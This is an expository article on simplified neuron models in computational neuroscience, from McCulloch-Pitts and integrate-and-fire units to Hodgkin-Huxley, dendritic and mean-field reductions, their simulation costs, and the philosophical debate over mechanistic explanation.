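# Minimal models in computational neuroscience: which details of neurons matter for computation, and what simplified neurons leave out

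## What a minimal model of a neuron is

Computational neuroscience studies nervous systems through mathematical models and computer simulations, which vary widely in how much biology they include. Some models treat a nerve cell as a switch that is either on or off, while others track the flow of several kinds of charged particle through hundreds of sections of the cell. A minimal model keeps only the features its builders think are necessary to produce the behaviour they want to explain. Abbott (2008), in *Theoretical Neuroscience Rising*, calls finding this minimum set a key part of model building, because anything beyond it makes a model harder to understand and evaluate.

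Nobody has a general list of the details a minimal model must include. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of efforts to simulate whole brains, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe which biological details are necessary as a central, unresolved question. Their candidates include direct electrical contacts between cells, particular proteins, and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

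### The parts of a neuron

A neuron is a cell that passes electrical signals to other cells. Most of its inputs arrive on the dendrites, branching fibres that spread out from the cell body. A single longer fibre, the axon, carries the output away. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. At chemical synapses, the most common kind, the sending cell releases a substance that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage.

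That voltage exists because a thin fatty membrane insulates the inside of the cell fairly well from the outside. Proteins that span the membrane, called ion channels, open and close to let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through. The voltage difference between inside and outside is the membrane potential, which is roughly −70 millivolts (mV) in a resting neuron. Inputs shift it. If it climbs past a critical level, sodium channels open in large numbers, and the voltage rises by about 100 mV and falls back within a millisecond or two. This event, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon and activates the synapses at the far end.

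### Abstraction and idealisation

A modeller can simplify a neuron by abstraction, which leaves out a detail, or by idealisation, which describes something in a way the modeller knows to be inaccurate. As Stuart and Kozlov (2024) recount in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, the philosopher Martin Thomson-Jones held that idealisation "requires the assertion of a falsehood", whereas abstraction "involves the omission of a truth". Sanchez Dorado, in *Abstraction as Strategy*, gives the perfectly rational consumer and the frictionless plane as examples of familiar idealisations from other sciences.

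*On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) illustrates abstraction and idealisation with the cable equation, which describes how voltage spreads along a nerve fibre. The equation is an abstraction because it leaves out the structures inside the cell, the behaviour of individual ion channels and the electrical influence of neighbouring neurons. It is also an idealisation because it treats the current through the membrane as strictly proportional to voltage, which it isn't.

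A researcher can check an abstraction by adding the missing detail and seeing whether the result changes. Checking an idealisation requires replacing a false assumption with a truer one, and the rest of the model may not work after the change. The most common idealisation in the field is the point neuron, a model neuron without dendrites whose state sits at a single point. Besides omitting dendrites, it falsely assumes that every synapse acts at the same spot, so the location of an input makes no difference.

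### From a switch to a branching cell

The oldest model of a neuron in wide use as a unit of computation is also nearly the simplest. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) bases it on the fact that a neuron either fires or does not. At each time step, the unit outputs a 1 if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active; otherwise it outputs a 0. With two excitatory inputs and a threshold of two, the unit fires only when both inputs are active, so it computes the logical operation AND. With a threshold of one, it computes OR. A network of such units can therefore represent a logical expression.

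The McCulloch-Pitts neuron keeps the all-or-none spike, the threshold and the wiring, but omits the membrane potential and everything that happens between time steps. McCulloch and Pitts said they chose the physical assumptions "most convenient for the calculus". They justified this by showing that many rival physiological assumptions are equivalent, meaning that for any network built on one, a network built on another gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. The equivalence therefore doesn't help predict how fast a real circuit responds. Piccinini (2004) quotes the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin, who recalled that neurobiologists ignored the theory altogether and that its enthusiasts went on to found artificial intelligence.

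A rate unit replaces the 0 or 1 with a continuous number that stands for the neuron's firing rate:

r = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are the firing rates of the inputs, the w's are the strengths of the synapses, and f is a fixed curve that turns total input into output. Most artificial neural networks consist of units like this. The rate unit represents graded responses but leaves out the timing of individual spikes. One argument for leaving it out is that when an animal sees the same picture many times, a given cortical neuron usually spikes at different moments on each trial, while its average response across trials follows a smooth and repeatable course.

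The textbook chapter *Neural primitives of thought* presents evidence for and against the need to model spike timing. In the retina, a decoder that uses spike timing identifies stimuli as well as the animal does, while one that discards timing does far worse. In a cortical area that handles visual motion, however, the firing rates of single neurons predict which way a monkey will judge a pattern to be moving. The best evidence that timing matters for behaviour comes from the early stages of sensory processing, so a rate unit is a safer model of a neuron deeper in the brain than near the eye. This is only a tendency, because researchers have more rate data than timing data to compare with behaviour.

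#### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron brings back the membrane potential and the spike. Abbott traces it to work by Louis Lapicque in 1907. It is a point neuron that sums its input, leaks charge, and emits a spike and resets at a threshold. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, in the online textbook Neuronal Dynamics, derives the equation from elementary electricity. The membrane is a good insulator, so it stores charge like a capacitor (capacitance C). It is not a perfect insulator, so charge seeps out as if through a resistor (resistance R). An input current I must split between the two paths, and this gives

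τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R·I

where V is the membrane potential, E its resting value, and τ = R·C the membrane time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage forgets past input. When V reaches the threshold, the modeller records a spike and puts V back to a reset value. Nothing in the model describes the shape of the spike. The justification is that all the spikes of a given neuron look much the same, so their shape can't carry information and only their times can.

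A worked case shows how the model behaves. Let the time constant be 20 milliseconds (ms), the threshold 15 mV above rest, and the reset value the resting potential itself. Apply a steady current strong enough to hold the voltage 20 mV above rest if there were no threshold (that is, R·I = 20 mV). Starting from rest, the voltage after t milliseconds stands

20 × (1 − e^(−t/20)) mV

above its resting value. It reaches 15 mV when e^(−t/20) has fallen to 5/20, and so

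t = 20 ln(20/5) ≈ 28 ms.

Then the voltage resets and the climb begins again. The neuron fires every 28 ms, or about 36 times a second, with perfect regularity.

The firing rate rises with the drive, but not in proportion. At 30 mV the interval is 20 ln(30/15), about 14 ms, so a 50% increase in drive doubles the rate to 72 spikes a second. At 16 mV the rate is 18 spikes a second. At 15 mV or below the neuron never fires, because the leak balances the input before the voltage reaches threshold. The curve of firing rate against drive could serve as the f of a rate unit, so the rate unit loses very little when the input is steady.

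Without the leak, the voltage rises at a constant 1 mV per millisecond and reaches threshold in 15 ms, so the neuron fires 67 spikes a second instead of 36. Any drive, however weak, would eventually produce a spike. The leak is therefore worth including in the model if the question concerns weak inputs or inputs spread out in time.

Many real neurons adapt, firing more and more slowly under constant input, and some fire in bursts. The LIF neuron can do neither, because its present voltage is the only trace of its past. Its threshold is also fixed, whereas a real neuron's threshold can depend on recent input. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, describes a cell in which a brief pulse raises the voltage by 10 mV without causing a spike, but the same pulse makes the cell fire if it follows a short inhibitory input.

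#### Izhikevich's model

Eugene Izhikevich's own model, which he published in 2003, adds a second variable and a squared term:

dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bV − u)

When the voltage V reaches 30 mV, it resets to c, and u increases by d. The variable u represents the slower currents that pull the voltage back down after it rises. Once the voltage is high enough, the squared term makes it rise faster and faster, so 30 mV is the peak of the spike. The threshold for firing is lower and changes with the neuron's recent activity. The parameters a, b, c and d determine how the cell fires.

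Izhikevich listed 20 firing behaviours of real neurons, including adaptation, several kinds of bursting, and spikes that follow release from inhibition. He reproduced each of them with some choice of the model's four parameters, a, b, c and d. He also argued that the model was the simplest that could do so. Without the second equation it could not burst, and without the squared term it would be linear and equivalent to an existing, more limited model. The four parameters don't correspond to measurable parts of a neuron, such as ion channels, so the model cannot predict the effect of a drug that blocks potassium channels.

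#### Hodgkin and Huxley's model

The model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 has exactly that link. They measured the currents through the membrane of a squid's giant axon and wrote the voltage equation as a sum of those currents:

C dV/dt = −36n⁴(V − E_K) − 120m³h(V − E_Na) − 0.3(V − E_L) + I

The three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a leak. The numbers are the largest conductances the membrane can reach, in millisiemens per square centimetre, and each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current is zero. The variables n, m and h range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows its own equation, with rates that depend on voltage. A spike begins when a modest rise in voltage opens the sodium gates (m). The inflow of sodium raises the voltage further, and then the slower variables shut off sodium (h) and let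 potassium out (n). The model produces this sequence without an explicit rule for a threshold or a spike.

O'Leary, Sutton and Marder, in *Computational models in the age of large datasets*, consider the model almost unique in its impact and in how completely it fitted its data. They attribute this to good biological intuition and a clever choice of experimental preparation. The basic model is still a point neuron, since it describes one patch of membrane.

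#### Biophysically detailed models

A biophysically detailed model represents the neuron as many connected compartments that follow its branching shape, rather than as a single point. Each compartment has its own ion channels and Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations, and current flows between neighbouring compartments. The position of a synapse therefore matters, as do local events within a branch.

A detailed compartmental model is hard to treat as the standard for judging other models, because each compartment needs parameter values, and most of these come from guesses or fitting. O'Leary and colleagues consider detailed models often the least satisfying kind, because unmeasured quantities affect them most. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, since a model built from the average parameters of several real neurons can behave like none of them. Different parameter settings can also produce the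 same behaviour (degeneracy), so a good fit does not show that the settings are right.

*Is realistic neuronal modeling realistic?* tested three publicly available models of layer 5 pyramidal neurons, large cells of the cerebral cortex, on three simple computational challenges. The models performed poorly on problems beyond those they were designed for. Three models of one cell type is a small sample, but the result supports Abbott's remark that "realistic", as a label for a model, is a sociological term and not a scientific one.

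### What the models cost to simulate

Computing time is the usual practical reason for choosing a simpler neuron. Izhikevich's 2004 paper supplied the figures that modellers have repeated ever since. He counted the arithmetic operations needed to simulate one millisecond in the life of one neuron:

| Model | Variables | Operations per simulated millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| LIF | 1 | about 5 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire (LIF with a squared voltage term) | 1 | 7 |
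| Izhikevich | 2 | 13 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 2 | 72 |
| Morris–Lecar | 2 | 600 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 4 | 1,200 |

These differences in computation come mostly from tracing the shape of the spike, which forces the computer to take steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and from the exponential functions in the channel equations. The number of variables does not explain them. The Morris–Lecar model, originally a description of barnacle muscle, has two variables like Izhikevich's but needs 46 times as much computation. Izhikevich concluded that his model could produce behaviour as varied as the Hodgkin–Huxley model's with nearly as little computation as the LIF neuron. He told modellers to avoid the LIF neuron "by all means" unless they wanted to prove mathematical results.

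The weak point of the count is the size of the time step, because a model that is inaccurate at one step per millisecond needs smaller steps and therefore more computation. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, solved the LIF, Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley equations by three numerical methods and compared how much computation each model needed at the time step that gave an accurate solution. The LIF neuron still needed the least, but the Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models needed comparable amounts.

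Simulated spikes in Izhikevich's model drift from their correct times because of the reset. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017), in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, explain that the voltage is rising very steeply when the reset occurs, so a small error in the reset's timing causes a large error in the recovery variable u. That error carries over into the next interval, and the drift grows. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no reset, and their simulated spikes hardly drift. In *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation* (2020), the same researchers measured processor time instead of counting operations, and went further than Skocik and Long. They found that the Hodgkin–Huxley model was accurate and took little processor time, while Izhikevich's took the most of the models they tested.

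These tests covered only regular spiking, and they compared each simulation with a very precise solution of the same equations, not with a living cell. A spike that comes a few milliseconds late may not matter to someone who wants a network with roughly the right mixture of bursting and adapting cells. But the objection is serious for work on precise spike timing, which was Izhikevich's stated purpose.

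The older figures are still used. *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026), a survey, recommends Izhikevich's model for large simulations, citing its efficiency. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) estimates that the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron needs about 24 times as much computation per step as the LIF neuron, and about 240 times as much for the same simulated time because its steps are smaller. The same comparison uses the disputed assumption that Izhikevich's model can run with a one-millisecond step.

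### Matching the detail to the question

According to *How Good are Neuron Models?*, electrophysiologists generally prefer biophysical models, whose channels they know from the laboratory, while theoreticians typically prefer simple ones. Izhikevich held that the choice depends on the problem. Studying how firing changes with the density of a particular channel requires a model that includes channels. Naud and Gerstner (2012) argue in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models* that questions about coding or computation don't require modeling every detail of ionic flow.

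Peter Dayan and Larry Abbott's textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* divides models into descriptive, mechanistic and interpretive ones. Rao (2017), teaching from the book, says that descriptive models address what neurons do, such as how their firing encodes the outside world. Mechanistic models address how neurons do it, and interpretive models address why a circuit works the way it does, in terms of the job it performs.

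Levenstein and colleagues illustrate all three kinds of model with place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. A descriptive model is an equation relating firing to position. A mechanistic model shows how inputs and connections generate this firing. An interpretive model, which they prefer to call "normative", gives a reason for place cells to exist by modeling a navigation task in which an animal needs an accurate code for its location. Only the mechanistic model might need a model neuron with a membrane, and even there a rate unit may be enough.

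A model's type depends on how researchers use it, not on its equations. Levenstein and colleagues point out that the integrate-and-fire model is descriptive when researchers use it to summarise a voltage trace, and mechanistic when they use it to explain how a neuron turns input into output. Hodgkin and Huxley originally called their equations an empirical description of changes in the membrane's permeability, but the equations are now the standard mechanistic account of the spike.

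Neuroscientists often teach this division alongside another, proposed by the vision theorist David Marr, as in INCF's online lesson *Models and Theory*. Marr separated three levels at which one can analyse a system that processes information: the computation (what problem it solves), the algorithm and representation (what steps it follows and how it encodes information), and the implementation (how it is physically built). A cash register and a pocket calculator both add, but they use different algorithms and very different hardware. Ion channels belong to the implementation, so a model of the computation can omit them without loss. Marr's levels do not replace Dayan and Abbott's types, because a mechanistic model may link any lower level to a higher one.

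Modellers who have settled on a question still choose between two strategies, which Levenstein and colleagues illustrate with associative memory, the recall of a whole pattern from a part of it. One strategy is to look for the most detailed model that the experimental evidence supports. For memory, this means networks of many-compartment pyramidal neurons with specific channels and drug effects. Researchers can check these models' predictions at the level of the cell, but the models easily go wrong if one parameter is missing or badly tuned. The other strategy is to look for the most abstract model that still produces the phenomenon. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network stores memories using units that take only the values +1 and −1. It makes no predictions about channels, but it can be analysed mathematically and does not depend on physiological facts that nobody has yet observed.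 Philosophers disagree about whether a model that omits so much explains less. Mathematicians can sometimes derive the simple model from the detailed one and so determine exactly what is lost by leaving out the details.

Without such a derivation, a simplification can look harmless for years. Abbott gives an example from the same line of memory models. The early ones let synapses grow stronger without limit, which real synapses cannot do, and they stored and recalled huge amounts of information. Researchers had mostly tested them on a fixed list of memories. In 1994, Daniel Amit and Stefano Fusi showed that storage capacity collapses when synapses have limits and the network has to keep learning, with new memories continually overwriting old ones.

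## When mathematics shows that a detail can be dropped

When mathematicians derive a simple model from a detailed one, each step depends on a condition, such as one process being much faster than another. If a neuron meets the condition, the modeller can drop the detail and estimate the resulting error. If it doesn't, the simple model fails, often in a way that the same mathematics predicts.

Many of the simple models in use come from four derivations. These remove ion-channel variables, the details of how a cell starts to fire, the branches of a dendritic tree, and the individual neurons in a population. A fifth derivation replaces slow potassium currents with a moving threshold. It is useful because researchers have checked it spike by spike against the detailed model.

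### Fewer variables in the Hodgkin–Huxley model

The four Hodgkin–Huxley equations, for the voltage V and the gates m, h and n, are hard to analyse, so researchers usually have to simulate them. If a model has only two variables, the neuron's state is a point on a flat graph. Researchers can use the graph to see where the point will settle and which inputs will cause a spike.

The derivation in Neuronal Dynamics' *Dimensionality Reduction and Phase Plane Analysis* has two steps. The first relies on a separation of timescales. The sodium gate m reaches equilibrium much sooner than h and n do, so the modeller replaces m with m∞(V), the value m would reach if the voltage were held constant. This removes one equation.

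The second step merges h and n. They change at similar speeds and mirror each other, since sodium channels shut off while potassium channels open. On a graph of h against n, the points traced during a spike stay close to a straight line, h = b − a·n. A single recovery variable w can then record the position along that line, with n = w/a and h = b − w. The voltage equation becomes

C dV/dt = −g_Na m∞(V)³(b − w)(V − E_Na) − g_K(w/a)⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L) + I

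where each g is a maximum conductance, and a second equation governs w.

The variables h and n both oppose the rise in voltage after a delay, but with the original parameters neither is strong enough alone to keep the model firing repeatedly. *Low-dimensional models of single neurons* (Chialva, González Boscá and Rotstein, 2022) explains that if a modeller fixes h at 1, or removes the potassium current, the model settles at a steady voltage.

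The first step has stronger mathematical support than the second. Rubin and Wechselberger (2007) proved in *Giant squid-hidden canard* that, near the point where a spike takes off, the four-variable system quickly approaches a three-variable one in which m follows the voltage. They describe the second step as purely empirical, because nothing in the equations requires h and n to lie on a line.

Treating the sodium activation gate m as instantaneous makes the model less accurate, even though a proof supports this step. Rubin and Wechselberger point out that m is faster than the other gates but slower than the voltage, so making it instantaneous speeds up the sodium current. Firing then begins at an input of about 4.06 microamperes per square centimetre (µA/cm²) instead of 6.25.

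Branco and Dilão (2024), in *Reduced Hodgkin–Huxley models based on the correlation between sodium and potassium gating*, took the steps in the opposite order, merging h and n before making m instantaneous. They set the leak current to zero in every version. They also found that the best line depends on the input: the constant b (with a = 1) is 0.86 at 8 µA/cm² and 0.73 at 100. Earlier researchers had used one value for all inputs. The intervals below come from the formulas that Branco and Dilão fitted to their simulations:

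| Model | Lowest input that sustains firing (µA/cm²) | Interval between spikes at 10 µA/cm² | Interval at 100 µA/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables | 3.15 | 14.7 ms | 6.6 ms |
| Three (h and n merged) | 3.16 | 14.6 ms | 6.2 ms |
| Two (m also instantaneous) | 2.61 | 12.1 ms | 3.9 ms |

Merging h and n has no proof behind it, but it changes the intervals between spikes very little, partly because b is adjusted for each input. Most of the error comes from making m instantaneous. The theorem that justifies this step is exact only when the fast and slow timescales are infinitely far apart, and in a squid axon their separation is finite.

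Other failures change the kind of behaviour a model produces. When Rubin and Wechselberger doubled the time constant of h and kept the input the same, the four-variable model slowed from about 70 spikes a second to about 7, with small subthreshold voltage oscillations between spikes. A two-variable model cannot produce this pattern. Its path in the plane of its two variables cannot cross itself, so a repeating path must be a single loop, which is either a small oscillation or a spike. Chialva and colleagues also list bursting among the behaviours that need at least three variables, though Izhikevich's two-variable model can burst because its reset makes the state jump. Chaos also needs at least three variables, and simulations have given evidence of it in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

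Keeping h and n separate restores the mixed pattern, but at lower input currents than in the full model. With the time constant of h tripled, the pattern appears between about 9.8 and 16.2 µA/cm² in the full model and between 7.8 and 9.3 µA/cm² in the three-variable model. *Geometric singular perturbation analysis of the multiple-timescale Hodgkin-Huxley equations* (Kaklamanos, Popović and Kristiansen, 2022) derives a different three-variable reduction that also produces mixed patterns. The two-variable model is therefore reasonable for a cell that either rests or fires regularly, but poor for one whose slow gates might change speed.

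### Near the onset of firing

As its input rises, a Type I neuron starts firing at a rate close to zero and speeds up smoothly, while a Type II neuron jumps straight to a substantial rate. The same equation describes the onset of firing in all Type I neurons, whatever ion channels they have.

Close to the onset, the voltage moves so slowly that the other variables keep up with it, and dV/dt depends on V alone. Below the onset, the graph of dV/dt against V dips under zero between two voltages. The lower one is the resting potential and the upper one is the threshold. More input raises the whole curve. At a critical input I_c, the bottom of the dip just touches zero at some voltage V*, where rest and threshold merge. At that point both the height and the slope of the curve are zero, so the leading term that describes its shape is the squared one:

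dV/dt ≈ (I − I_c) + k(V − V*)²

Here k measures how sharply the curve bends, and the units of input are such that one unit raises dV/dt by one. Measuring voltage from V*, input from I_c, and choosing suitable units leaves

dV/dt = V² + I

When I is negative, the neuron rests at −√(−I) and has a threshold at +√(−I). When I is positive, nothing stops the voltage from rising. It travels from minus infinity to plus infinity in a finite time, which counts as one spike, and then starts again. Adding up the time spent at each voltage gives the interval between spikes:

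T = ∫ dV/(V² + I) = π/√I

The integral runs from −∞ to +∞, and the firing rate is 1/T = √I/π, so quadrupling the input above the onset doubles the rate.

Infinite voltages are awkward to handle, and substituting V = tan(θ/2) removes them. The equation becomes

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)I

where θ is an angle that moves round a circle, and the neuron spikes each time θ passes π. This is the theta model, which Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell published in 1986.

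The squared term is correct only near V = 0. The voltage goes far outside that region, but so briefly that the error is small. With I = 0.01, the interval between spikes lasts 31.4 time units, and the voltage is between −1 and 1 for 29.4 of them. The spike, including the channel behaviour that shapes it, takes up the remaining 6%, and this share shrinks as the input approaches the level where firing begins. Neurons with quite different channels therefore follow the same law, and philosophers have used this result in arguments about what minimal models explain.

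The condition is that rest and threshold merge on the path that the neuron follows when it spikes. The Hodgkin–Huxley model doesn't meet this condition because it is Type II. Branco and Dilão's formula gives about 57 spikes a second at the input where the model's resting state becomes unstable, whereas the square-root law would give a rate near zero. Chialva and colleagues show that the Morris–Lecar model can be Type I or Type II with the same currents, depending on its parameters, so a list of a cell's channels isn't enough to determine its type. Slow firing doesn't prove that a neuron is Type I, since Rubin and Wechselberger's slowed neuron, at 7 spikes a second, was still Type II.

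The law also becomes less accurate as the input grows. Far above the onset, the neuron no longer spends long near V*, and the spike takes up much of the interval.

### Turning slow currents into a moving threshold

Slow potassium currents, which persist long after a spike triggers them, usually cause the adaptation that the LIF neuron cannot show. An adapting threshold fitted to a neuron with these currents can predict its spikes, but not how they would change if the channels changed. Kobayashi and Kitano (2016), in *Impact of slow K+ currents on spike generation*, instead derived the threshold from the currents.

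Kobayashi and Kitano's detailed model was a point neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley currents, a calcium current and two slow potassium currents. The M-current responds to voltage, and the AHP current responds to calcium that enters during a spike. They replaced each spike with a simple pulse and found that the M-current then decays as a single exponential. The AHP current follows the difference of two exponentials, because calcium takes time to act. Each current also raises the voltage at which the cell fires, in proportion to the current's size.

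They then moved all these effects into the threshold. A variable u sums the input and leaks as in the LIF neuron, but never resets. The neuron spikes when u reaches a threshold θ, which jumps after each spike and decays again. For the M-current,

θ(t) = θ₀ + Σ [A e^(−s/τ) + B e^(−s/τ_M)]

where the sum runs over past spikes, s is the time since each one, and θ₀ is the threshold at rest. In their fitted example, θ₀ is 30.7 mV, A is 35.5 mV and B is 4.1 mV, while τ is 10 ms and τ_M is more than ten times as long. Fifty milliseconds after a spike, the first term has shrunk to about 0.2 mV, but most of the second remains. If the neuron fires again, the leftovers add up, and the spikes spread further apart.

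Since B is proportional to the M-current's maximum conductance, the reduced model can predict roughly what happens when a cell has twice as many M-current channels. The four parameters in Izhikevich's model are not tied to channel conductances in this way.

Kobayashi and Kitano tested the reduced model on 50 seconds of fluctuating input not used for fitting. They counted the spikes that fell within 4 ms of the detailed model's spikes and corrected for chance, so that a score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The average score was 0.854 with the M-current and 0.903 with the AHP current. They derived the form of the threshold but chose the values of θ₀, A and B to maximise this score on a separate recording, so the test supports the derivation only in part.

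The derivation assumes that spikes trigger the slow currents. The M-current can also switch on below threshold, and Kobayashi and Kitano warn that large voltage fluctuations may therefore reduce accuracy. In their test, however, scores with the M-current were higher for the noisier inputs (0.86 to 0.89) than for the calmer ones (0.81 to 0.85).

### Collapsing a dendritic tree into one cylinder

All the models so far treat the neuron as a single point. Around 1960 the biophysicist Wilfrid Rall worked out when one unbranched cylinder can replace a branching tree of dendrites without error.

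His rule follows from how easily current enters a long fibre. A wider fibre has more membrane for current to leak through, in proportion to its diameter d, and a larger cross-section for current to flow along, in proportion to d². The conductance at the entrance of the fibre is proportional to the square root of the product of these, which is d^(3/2). At a branch point, the conductances of the daughter branches add. If the parent has diameter D and

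D^(3/2) = d₁^(3/2) + d₂^(3/2)

then current arriving from the parent meets the same conductance as if the parent had simply continued. Two daughters of 1 micrometre (µm) each need a parent of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59 µm. A parent with the same cross-sectional area as the two daughters would be only 1.41 µm wide, which is too thin.

Length must be converted too, because the distance voltage spreads along a fibre is proportional to the square root of its diameter. A 200 µm length of the thin branches therefore corresponds to about 252 µm of the 1.59 µm cylinder. The converted cylinder has exactly the same membrane area as the two branches it replaces. Working inwards from the tips, a modeller can merge pairs of branches until only one cylinder is left.

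To be merged into a single cylinder, the branches must follow the 3/2-power rule, have the same membrane properties, and end at the same electrical distance from the cell body. Many real dendrites taper or end at different distances, so they meet these conditions only roughly. The membrane must also be passive, meaning that its conductance does not change with voltage.

Passivity matters because it makes the equations linear, so a modeller can split an input into parts and add up the responses. Suppose an electrode injects a current J into one of two matching daughter branches. This is equivalent to injecting J/2 into both, plus an extra J/2 into the first and −J/2 into the second. The effects of the extra currents cancel at the branch point and never reach the parent or the cell body, so the cell body responds exactly as if the current had entered the cylinder. They do not cancel inside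 the stimulated daughter, where the voltage is higher than in the cylinder.

Many dendrites contain channels that open when the local voltage rises, and the cylinder gets that voltage wrong. Ten inputs on one thin branch may open these channels when the same ten spread over two branches would not, but the cylinder treats both cases as identical. According to *Neural primitives of thought*, adding inputs together is a reasonably good approximation, particularly near the cell body, but studies have found some dendrites that respond by more than the sum and others that respond by less. Since Rall's proof no longer applies, researchers have used fitting to investigate whether a simple model can still imitate an active tree.

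Rall's result also shows when a neuron can be treated as a point, which requires its voltage to be nearly the same everywhere. The usual unit of electrical distance is the length constant, the distance over which a steady voltage falls to about 37% of its starting value in a very long fibre. A steady voltage at the cell body falls by only 2% on the way to the tip if the equivalent cylinder is 0.2 length constants long, but by 35% if it is one length constant long.

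### Replacing a population by its average rate

A mean-field model describes a population of neurons by a few quantities, such as its average firing rate. This works when each neuron receives many weak, nearly independent inputs, because their irregularities largely average out. Only the statistics of the input then matter, and neurons with the same input statistics fire at the same expected rate.

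The bridge from one neuron to the population is a function F, which gives the steady firing rate of a neuron for given rates of its inputs. The simplest mean-field equation is

T dν/dt = F(ν) − ν

where ν is the population's average rate and T is a short time window. The rate moves towards the value that F predicts from the current activity.

The average firing rate of a larger population stays closer to its expected value. In the version that *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reviews, the variance of the average rate in one window, given the activity in the window before, is F(1/T − F)/N, where F is the expected rate, T is the length of the window and N is the number of neurons. With a 5 ms window and an expected rate of 10 spikes a second, the standard deviation is about 0.5 spikes a second for 8,000 neurons and 4.4 for 100.

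The formula assumes that neurons fire independently once their shared input is fixed, that neurons in a population are alike, and that F keeps up with changes in the input. These assumptions suit irregular, weakly correlated activity. They fail when neurons fire in synchrony, when input changes quickly, or when the network is close to switching from one state to another. Such models keep the effects of synaptic timing and other cell properties that enter through F, but leave out individual spike times, specific wiring, dendrites and differences between cells.

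The review describes a comparison in which one omission mattered. In 2018 Yann Zerlaut and colleagues tested a mean-field model against a simulated network of 10,000 spiking neurons. The model matched the network's spontaneous activity well, though its average rates were slightly high. But after a strong stimulus, the network's voltage stayed low for hundreds of milliseconds and the model's did not. The neurons in the network adapted, whereas F, a steady-state function, does not depend on past activity. In 2019 Matteo di Volo and colleagues added one variable for the population's average adaptation current, and the model then reproduced the long dip.

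Derivations can also contain mistakes. Sami El Boustani and Alain Destexhe derived equations for both the average rate and its fluctuations, which the 2018 and 2019 models reused. When Destexhe and two colleagues re-derived the equations for the 2026 review, they found that the original had left out a term as large as those it kept. The error is greatest when inhibition is strong. If a rise of one spike a second in the population's rate causes feedback that lowers the next value by half a spike a second, the corrected variance is four times the published one. Earlier comparisons with spiking networks had seemed to support the original equations. The correction doesn't affect the whole-brain models in the same line of work, because they omit fluctuations.

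One mean-field model needs no approximation. Ernest Montbrió, Diego Pazó and Alex Roxin considered infinitely many neurons that obey dV/dt = V² + I, each connected to all the others with equal strength. The neurons' constant inputs follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on η with width Δ. Two equations then describe the population exactly:

dr/dt = Δ/π + 2rv

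dv/dt = v² + η + Jr − π²r²

Here r is the firing rate, v the average voltage and J the strength of the connections. If the neurons are identical and unconnected (Δ = 0 and J = 0), the steady firing rate is √η/π, the same as for the single neuron above. According to the review, "exact" here means matching this particular infinite network. The result does not automatically extend to finite networks or to synapses whose effect depends on the receiving cell's voltage.

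### What the simple model is equivalent to

A derivation relates one model to another, so it cannot show the effect of details that both omit. Kobayashi and Kitano's detailed neuron had no dendrites, so a score of 0.9 against it is no evidence that dendrites are unimportant. Similarly, Destexhe and his colleagues checked their corrected mean-field equations against exact solutions of the probability equation they had derived them from, and left the comparison with a spiking network for later work.

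Modellers often simplify neurons and synapses separately and then join them. Van der Scheer and Doelman (2017), in *Synapse fits neuron*, object that small errors in each part can produce large errors in the combined model, because both parts are nonlinear. They propose working backwards, starting with a guess at a simple rule for the complete path from one cell's input to the next cell's input. The modeller takes an accepted model of the neuron and calculates what the synapse would have to do for the guess to be right. Recordings from the synapse can then support or refute the guess.

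One study modeled the circuit that makes a squid jet away from danger. It started from the guess that the pathway acts as a threshold for escape, and used a simplified two-variable neuron model to derive the synapse. The derived synapse's responses agreed closely with published recordings from the squid's giant synapse. This tested the result against living tissue, not just against another model. However, the test covers a single synapse in a system with an unusually clear function, and a different simple rule might have fitted the same recordings.

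## Whether leaving out detail weakens an explanation

A modeller who derives a simple neuron model from a detailed one can work out how far their predictions differ. Whether the simple model also explains anything is a separate question, which philosophers of science have debated since 2011. Mechanists hold that a model explains how a neuron does something only if it describes some of the parts that do it. Their critics reply that some models explain because they leave those parts out. Experiments could settle some of the points in dispute, but others depend on what a person is willing to call an explanation.

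### What mechanists ask of a model

David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011 that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains only if it maps onto a mechanism. A mechanism here is a set of organised parts whose interactions produce some phenomenon. The mechanism of the spike, for example, includes sodium channels, potassium channels and the ions that pass through them. Under their model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M, the variables in the model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2015) quotes the requirement in full.

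The Hodgkin–Huxley equations now meet both conditions, because their gating variables and current terms correspond to channels that researchers have since identified. A curve fitted to a neuron's firing rate at each input current meets neither.

3M is a weaker requirement than it first sounds. Kaplan wrote that a model needs only one variable that corresponds to an identifiable part and one causal dependency that it gets right. By this standard the LIF neuron qualifies, because its resistance and capacitance belong to a real membrane and its leak term describes a real current. A mechanist can therefore accept a point neuron as explanatory.

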